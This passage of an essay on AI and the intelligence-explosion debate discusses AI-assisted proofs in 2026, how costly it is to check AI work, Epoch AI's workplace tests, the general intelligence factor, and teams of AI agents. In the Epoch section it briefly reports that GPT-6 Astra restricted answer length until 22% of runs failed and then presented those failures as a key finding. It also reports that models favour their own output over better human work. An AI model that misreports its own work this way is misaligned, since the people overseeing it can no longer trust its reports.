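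In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture by constructing arrangements that reach n^(1+δ) for some fixed δ. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. The improvement is small for any practical number of points, since n^0.014 reaches 2 only when n is about 3 × 10²¹, but the new arrangements eventually overtake Erdős's grids. Daniel Litt, a University of Toronto mathematician, called the disproof the first result an AI had produced autonomously that he found exciting in itself, according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026).

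The model found the construction and the argument for it, but people had posed the problem and developed the algebraic number theory that the model used. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that these tools were not new, although nobody seems to have applied them to this problem before. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical work, said that it "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Several experts thought a proof of the conjecture would have been richer than a counterexample, because it would probably have required new ideas useful elsewhere. Quanta Magazine notes that human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks.

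It is harder to establish how much selecting people did. OpenAI has not disclosed its prompts, the number of attempts or the computing cost, according to the newsletter Natural 20, and outside experts saw only an edited version of the model's reasoning. If the company tried hundreds of famous problems and announced only the one its model solved, the result would still be new, but the model would be less reliable than the announcement suggests.

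### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which move points according to polynomial formulas. For example, the map

(x, y) → (x + y², y)

is easy to undo by subtracting the square of the second coordinate from the first. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks a small region around each point. Here it is 1 everywhere. According to the conjecture, another polynomial map can undo any polynomial map whose determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere.

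On 20 July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a map in three variables that meets the condition but that no polynomial map can undo. His announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work leading to the map (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026). Anyone can check the counterexample by multiplying out the determinant and finding two different points that the map sends to the same place. The mathematician Terence Tao observed in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, that the map is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. The model must therefore have narrowed the search somehow.

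An answer that is easy to check may still be hard to explain. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, explains why certain combinations of variables appear in the map, but not why it has the coefficients it does. The discovery also did not immediately become part of the model's knowledge. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook (2026) asked Claude about the conjecture a couple of days later, and it answered that nobody had found a counterexample.

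### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann formulated in 1859, concerns the zeta function, whose values encode the distribution of prime numbers. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that the hypothesis places all the function's non-trivial zeros on a single line, which limits as tightly as possible how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. Alpöge released a proof on 20 November. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, no paper accompanied it because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

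Alpöge describes a joint effort in his account, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that had worked in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. From there, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me". One of its contributions was to propose a chain of theta lifts of length √X for a sum over the numbers up to X. Theta lifts are constructions that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Alpöge expected a chain of this length to astonish other mathematicians.

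Other people supplied most of the theory behind the Riemann proof. Tao (2026) writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that, on a first look, the proof seemed to use the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a large project connecting number theory with the study of symmetry. Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine, whose article Torres summarises, contrasts Alpöge's months of guided work with the 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. So although the Riemann proof is the most famous of these results, it is weaker evidence than the unit distance problem of what a model can do without an expert.

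Alpöge's timeline of the work begins with an announcement OpenAI made on 6 October, the day it released hundreds of papers of AI-generated mathematics. Models used to start from a literature written only by people, but it now includes results from other models, each of which can be a step towards the next.

Checking the proof took about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities explain in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled the proof, two programs confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several independent checkers accepted it. One of these checked the entire proof in less than 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's log in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

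That speed depended on years of human work on Lean and Mathlib, and on a proof checker that Breitner had just created. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that the checker comes with a proof of its own correctness, and that he created it partly because AI models had become good at finding bugs in the older checkers. Without such tools, few people would have read a proof of this length. One expert quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* said that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization".

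These results refute the strict version of the ceiling, at least in mathematics. People provided the problems and the theory, as defenders of the ceiling can point out, but nearly every human mathematician also relies on problems and theory from other people.

### Work that is expensive to check

Mathematics may be a special case because a computer can check a formal proof so cheaply. Suppose an attempt costs a, checking it costs c, and a fraction p of attempts succeed. On average, each confirmed success costs

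(a + c) / p

If an attempt costs $1 and one in a thousand succeeds, each success costs an average of $1,010 when a computer checks every attempt for one cent, and $201,000 when an expert has to spend $200 worth of time checking each one. A developer who wants to train a model on its successes needs many thousands of them, and faces this difference for each.

Epoch AI has tested models on tasks from its own staff's jobs. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) described 11 such tasks in *The Epoch Brief*, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria that an employee would have to meet. Both did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of answers so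 tightly that 22% of the runs produced none, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. The same model scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematical problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

Epoch AI tested newer models in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the staff standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. This preference matters most for self-improvement, because a model that cannot identify the better of two reports cannot replace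 the human grader.

If AI could not go beyond human work, we would expect it to reuse existing ideas, but most human researchers also do that most of the time. And if the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best model gained 17 points in about a month. Scores have also risen on the Remote Labor Index, where people judge whether an AI's work on a freelance project is at least as good as a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best score has risen from 2.5% to 15.8%, which is still less than one project in six.

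Research on AI itself falls between these cases, because a computer can measure whether a new training method works, but only after an expensive run. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to invent a method as good as one in a human paper they had never seen. The models' best efforts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, despite experiments costing thousands of dollars. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, since the paper described a success that many human researchers given the same assignment would also have failed to match. Still, the result suggests that an objective measure is not enough if each measurement is slow.

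Success therefore seems to depend heavily on cheap checking at present, though less so as models become more reliable. When half of all attempts succeed, a confirmed success costs only $402, even with the $200 expert checking each attempt. Skills learned on checkable problems may also carry over to others, but the gap between FrontierMath and Epoch's tasks suggests that so far they do so only partly.

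### Which social and labour claims survive

The three results are clearly consistent with the historical claim. Each started from a problem posed by humans and relied on theories that generations of mathematicians had built. Tim Gowers, a Fields Medalist, observed that OpenAI's model had used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans" for the unit distance problem. But he also thought that no human should get credit for the solution itself, Quanta Magazine reports. Treating models as a cultural technology that passes on what people know explains his first remark but not his second.

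The claim that AI will always need fresh human labour is less secure. Automatic checks have replaced human ratings for much of mathematics and programming, while demand for expert judgement has grown in fields such as finance, where no such checks exist. The need for human labour can also disappear one task at a time. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from its October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Data workers therefore have the most bargaining power where their judgement is hardest to reduce to a rule, but they may lose that power if they teach a model to judge as they do.

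Mathematicians have begun to argue about the purpose of their labour. Thousands have signed the Leiden Declaration, published in June, which states that AI "may obscure, but does not replace, the collective human labor behind a result". In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) describes a widespread view that the real aim was always human understanding, and that proofs were a proxy for it. He proposes giving academic credit for explanations that make a result seem natural, as universities have long done for new proofs.

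An AI solution could even make understanding harder to gain. In September, Tao (2026) discussed a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, which matters less for its applications than for the ideas people develop while trying to solve it. He worried that a mostly AI-generated solution might spoil the problem as a source of further advances. By 20 November, Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had produced such a solution, with heavy use of AI. Tao found its general strategy clear but thought the paper still needed work to be a properly written proof.

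## Whether general intelligence is one ability that one system can hold

GPT-6 Astra solves nearly all the hardest FrontierMath problems but falls well short of Epoch AI's staff at ordinary research work. This would be odd in a person, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on most others. The English psychologist Charles Spearman described this pattern in 1904 and proposed a single cause, general intelligence, or g. People who forecast an intelligence explosion often imagine one system with an enormous amount of something like g.

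### What g measures

Spearman noticed that pupils who excelled in one school subject usually did well in the others. To measure such a pattern, psychologists look for the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between people. If there are k tests, and every pair has the same correlation r, this first factor's share of the variation is

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

A single factor can explain 20% of the variation in scores on five unrelated tests, and 44% if the tests all correlate with each other at 0.3. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, puts the typical share explained by the general factor, g, at 40–60% for human tests. Scores on g also help to predict people's education, job performance and health.

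A common factor does not prove a common cause. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that tests drawing on overlapping sets of abilities would produce the same pattern. Suppose the mind has 100 small, unrelated abilities, and each test draws on 30 of them at random. Two tests will share about nine abilities, so their scores will correlate at about 9/30, or 0.3. Across five such tests, the first factor accounts for about 44% of the variance, although none of the 100 abilities is general. Abilities may also strengthen one another. Reading improves a child's vocabulary, for example, and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier.

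Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical pattern of correlations between test scores, from psychological g, a real capacity that causes it. Hardly anyone disputes the pattern, but psychologists have argued for over a century about the capacity. Even psychological g would only explain why some people do better than others. If everyone's scores doubled overnight, the correlations between tests would be exactly the same, so g gives no indication of how far intelligence could rise.

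### A common factor in AI models

AI models show a stronger common factor than people do. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found that one factor accounted for 66% of the variation among 591 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a share of 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer reports 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks.

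These figures probably overstate how general the models are. If researchers measured the height, vocabulary and running speed of children aged five to fifteen, all three would correlate strongly because all three increase with age. Similarly, newer models tend to beat older ones at everything. Models also learn from much of the same text, and their developers work to raise scores on the same benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac declined to call their factor general intelligence, partly because the benchmarks were too alike.

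The factor may also be weakening. Krakauer found that it captured 92% of the variation on four benchmarks among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 onward, when reasoning models arrived. With so few models, the drop could be chance, but it fits the uneven results Epoch AI found in 2026.

Uneven abilities make it harder to rank models. Suppose one model scores 95 in mathematics and 60 in office work, while another scores 75 and 78. The first has the higher average, but if office work counts for 60% of the total, the second wins by 76.8 to 74. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goal in many environments, and argues that reducing it to a single number requires arbitrary choices. The definition is close to Legg and Hutter's informal one, but the paper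 rejects turning it into a formula, as they did.

### Kelly's many dimensions

The writer Kevin Kelly made a broader version of this argument in 2017. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium, he points out that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel remembers where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do. Kelly concludes that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He expects engineers to create many new kinds of mind, each better than ours in some ways and worse in others.

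The conclusion does not follow from the example. A machine that did better than people at every task they care about would be smarter than people, however one weighted the tasks. Kelly does not think any machine will manage this, because designers have to make trade-offs, and a tool that does everything will not be the best at anything. Trade-offs are severe for a brain that has to fit inside a skull, but milder for a data centre, whose owner can add computers. A general model can also call on specialised programs; for example, a language model that plays chess badly can run a chess engine.

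Kelly compares AI to the machines of the Industrial Revolution, none of which could outdo an average person at every physical task. Those machines still transformed physical work, so the comparison suggests that AI could transform mental work without a single machine that excels at everything. He also asks why human intelligence could not be the maximum, but in chess, at least, it clearly is not.

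Kelly's best evidence against an explosion comes from Kurzweil. When Kelly asked him for proof that AI was improving exponentially, Kurzweil replied that it improves by levels. Each new level takes exponentially more computation, so exponential growth in computing adds levels at a steady rate. Kelly calls this almost the opposite of an explosion. It is less dramatic than Good's version, but steady progress could still have accelerating effects if each level made far more tasks possible than the last.

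### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025 two AI researchers argued in public about whether any intelligence is general. Yann LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that he considers human intelligence highly specialised and cites chess, at which people are terrible compared with machines. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025) quotes him as saying that people are "general in all of the problems that we can imagine". He argued that this is why people seem general to themselves, although there are many problems they cannot imagine.

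Counting supports him. Writing out a rule that gives a yes or no for every combination of 60 yes-or-no inputs takes a table with 2⁶⁰ entries, or about 10¹⁸. The brain has perhaps 10¹⁵ connections at most, so it could not store most such rules. It can learn only the tiny minority that have a pattern it can exploit.

Demis Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but argued that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, which could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He added that people evolved for hunting and gathering, yet invented chess, science and the Boeing 747.

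LeCun's claim holds across all possible problems, but Hassabis gives the better account of the problems people actually meet. The appeal to Turing machines is weaker than it sounds because no one has unlimited time. Kelly had already objected that two systems able to compute the same things are not equivalent in practice if one takes a million years to do it.

The outcome matters little for the singularity, because if human intelligence is specialised, a machine needs only the same specialities to match it. LeCun does not deny that machines could exceed us. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*, he later co-wrote a paper proposing such intelligence as a better goal than AGI. His real disagreement with Hassabis is over whether today's language models are the way to build such machines.

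### Do groups have a general intelligence?

Psychologists have also looked for a common factor in groups. *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) reports tests of 699 people in groups of two to five. In the first study, 40 groups of three solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgements and planned a shopping trip, among other tasks. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.28. One factor, named c, captured 43% of the variation. (The formula above gives 42% for five tasks with that correlation.) In the second study, of 152 groups, it captured 44%.

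A group's c score predicted how well it later played checkers against a computer, with a correlation of 0.52. The average intelligence of the members correlated only weakly with c, at 0.15 across both studies. Groups did better if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and worse if a few people did most of the talking.

If c is real, it supports the strong claim that intelligence can belong to a group. But other researchers have had trouble finding it. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) reviewed 19 samples of groups. Woolley or her collaborators reproduced the factor every time they tried, but every independent attempt failed at least partly. In one unpublished thesis, 64 groups did three tasks and the first factor explained 33% of the variation, which is what three unrelated tasks would give. Across eight samples, the correlation between c and performance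 on later tasks was 0.26, half the original figure. About 80% of the studies were too small to detect such effects reliably.

In the same year Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, which Woolley co-wrote, combined 22 studies of 1,356 groups and found strong support for c. The way members worked together predicted it best, followed by their individual skill. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, object that all 22 studies came from the same research team and that only about half had been published. In their own experiment with 29 groups of students, two factors fitted the results better than one. They also cite three studies by Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta in which members' IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups.

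Woolley's side has since refined its position in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025), which reanalysed the same number of studies and groups and found a hierarchy with separate factors for memory, attention and reasoning. The evidence for a single group intelligence is therefore much weaker than the evidence for g. Still, the way a group of people or machines works together quite likely affects what it can do.

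### Societies of thought

Evans and colleagues believe that something like a group discussion takes place inside individual AI models. Their evidence comes from a paper Evans co-wrote, *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which analyses the text that reasoning models write before they answer.

The researchers gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models and, for comparison, to ordinary models. They used another language model to detect four signs of conversation in the resulting texts: questions followed by answers, changes of perspective, conflicts between perspectives, and reconciliation. The share of texts containing questions followed by answers was about 35 percentage points higher for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 than for a comparable ordinary model, after allowing for length. The researchers also used the judging model to divide the texts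 into voices with different personalities and expertise. It divided the text for one chemistry problem, for example, into five voices, including a sceptical checker.

To test whether conversation improves reasoning, Kim and colleagues altered the internal activity of a smaller model while it solved arithmetic puzzles. In one puzzle, the model has to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, and can answer (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They found a feature that becomes active on words such as "Oh!" in conversation. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8% when they strengthened the feature, and fell to 23.8% when they suppressed it.

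They also trained small models on these puzzles, and conversational behaviour increased even though they rewarded only correct, properly formatted answers. Models first trained on examples of dialogue learned faster than models first trained on monologues. After 40 steps, one model reached 38% accuracy with dialogue and 28% with monologue. But the same model without either kind of preparation eventually caught up with the dialogue version.

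This is good evidence that the conversational style goes with better reasoning, but weaker evidence that the reasoning is social. Amplifying the "Oh!" feature also made the model check its work more often. People often write "wait" or "but" just before they correct themselves, so a model trained on their writing may connect those words with looking for mistakes. Amplifying a random conversational feature improved accuracy by only about four points more than amplifying a random feature of another kind. Kim and colleagues are probably right that the effect isn't merely stylistic and changes how the model searches. A better test of the social explanation would compare dialogues with monologues that contain just as much checking.

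The judging model had identified speakers in transcripts of human debates, with 82% accuracy for two speakers. But those debates had several actual speakers, while the voices the judging model finds in a model's text all come from the same network and draw on the same knowledge. The test therefore does not show that these voices are separate in any deeper sense.

If Kim and colleagues are entirely right, one system can reproduce the useful parts of a discussion by itself. Their result would therefore not support the view that social intelligence rules out a powerful single system.

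### Copies as a society

Social critics of the singularity argue that human intelligence depends on many people who share knowledge and divide up their work, but this premise does not by itself rule out an intelligence explosion. A company can run thousands of copies of an AI model, give each a different job, and let them exchange results. If societies are more intelligent than individuals, a society of machines could be more intelligent than a single machine, and it could grow much faster than a human population. Evans and colleagues accept the social premise and still predict an explosion.

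The critics can still answer that copies make a poor society. Human colleagues have different training and experience, so one often notices what another has missed. Copies have the same training, and even models from different companies make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

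A correlation that high removes most of the benefit of asking several models. If n forecasters are equally accurate and each pair's errors correlate at ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and a million are worth 1.3. At a correlation of 0.2, three people are worth 2.1, and a large crowd is worth five.

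The problem may not disappear as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to agree more on their wrong answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%.

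At least one of the 15 models was still right on 98.4% of the questions, but the group could not identify which answer was correct. A society of similar machines is therefore much more useful where answers are easy to check, as they often are in mathematics and programming.

### What teams of AI agents can do

In experiments, teams of agents have done much better than a single agent on some tasks and much worse on others. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025; a different team from the one behind the societies of thought) compared 260 combinations of model, task and team structure with the same total computing. On financial analysis, which agents can split into parts, the best kind of team scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On a game that required planning a sequence of dependent steps, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to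 70%.

Each agent on a team has to summarise what it has learned for the others, and these summaries lose information. Copies share the knowledge they gained in training, but not what each discovers during the task. Dividing a fixed amount of computing power also leaves each agent with less for its own work. Adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent could do more than about 45% of a task successfully. Agents that worked separately and pooled their results amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times when a central agent checked the work.

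Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, studied larger groups of agents on 12 long tasks, such as speeding up programs and writing formal proofs. A computer scored every attempt, and only the best one counted. Ten teams of ten did better than 100 agents working alone on ten of the tasks, including a proof task where the teams scored 54.8 out of 100 and the lone agents 19.0. The ten teams also beat a single team of 100 by 8% to 30% on all four tasks where the two were compared. Single teams scored lower with 100 members than with 64.

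The agents in each small team shared discoveries on a forum. On one task, a team of ten averaged 79.0, while the best of ten separate agents averaged 69.1. Using several teams then provides more chances of an unusually good result. If team scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of N teams is expected to score roughly

μ + σ√(2 ln N)

The exact figures, rounded, are 1.5 standard deviations above the mean for ten teams, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000, so each tenfold increase in the number of teams adds less than the one before. In Henrich's model of human skills, the benefit of a larger population also grows slowly. An explosion that relied only on adding copies would quickly run into these diminishing returns, so the agents, or the way they cooperate, would also have to improve.

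Adding a manager made the teams perform worse in these experiments, whereas a central agent helped contain errors in the earlier ones. The results may differ because Wang and colleagues had an automatic scorer to discard bad work, so a manager had less to contribute.

In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) asked agents to recreate 200 programs that they could run without seeing the code. Teams did better than single agents but cost three to seven times as much. The extra agents helped most with exploring the program and planning before any code was written. When more than four agents wrote code, they split it into more files than the lead agent could easily combine.

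The exploring agents could also be cheap. A team with a strong lead agent and weaker planners improved 47.5% as much as an all-strong team, for 13.9% of the extra cost. This applies Babbage's principle of buying each grade of skill separately to machines. In a different test, which supplied an outline of the code, planning mattered less and extra agents were most useful for writing the code. A society of machines, like a factory, therefore needs a division of labour suited to each job.

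### What the forecast requires

A collection of specialised programs could start an intelligence explosion if together they did everything that AI research involves, so an explosion requires neither a single mind nor psychological g.

The range of abilities matters much more. If people still had to choose the experiments, they would be the bottleneck however well machines could program. The weakest necessary ability is therefore more informative than a general index of abilities. Some of a society's abilities also depend on things outside any model, such as chip factories and their workers' tacit knowledge.

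Additional copies add labour, but they may not contribute anything new. On questions whose answers can't be reliably checked, a laboratory with a million agents may have little more than one opinion. The number of minds matters more for control than for speed. A million copies that follow one company's instructions could act together as a single agent, even if each thinks separately.
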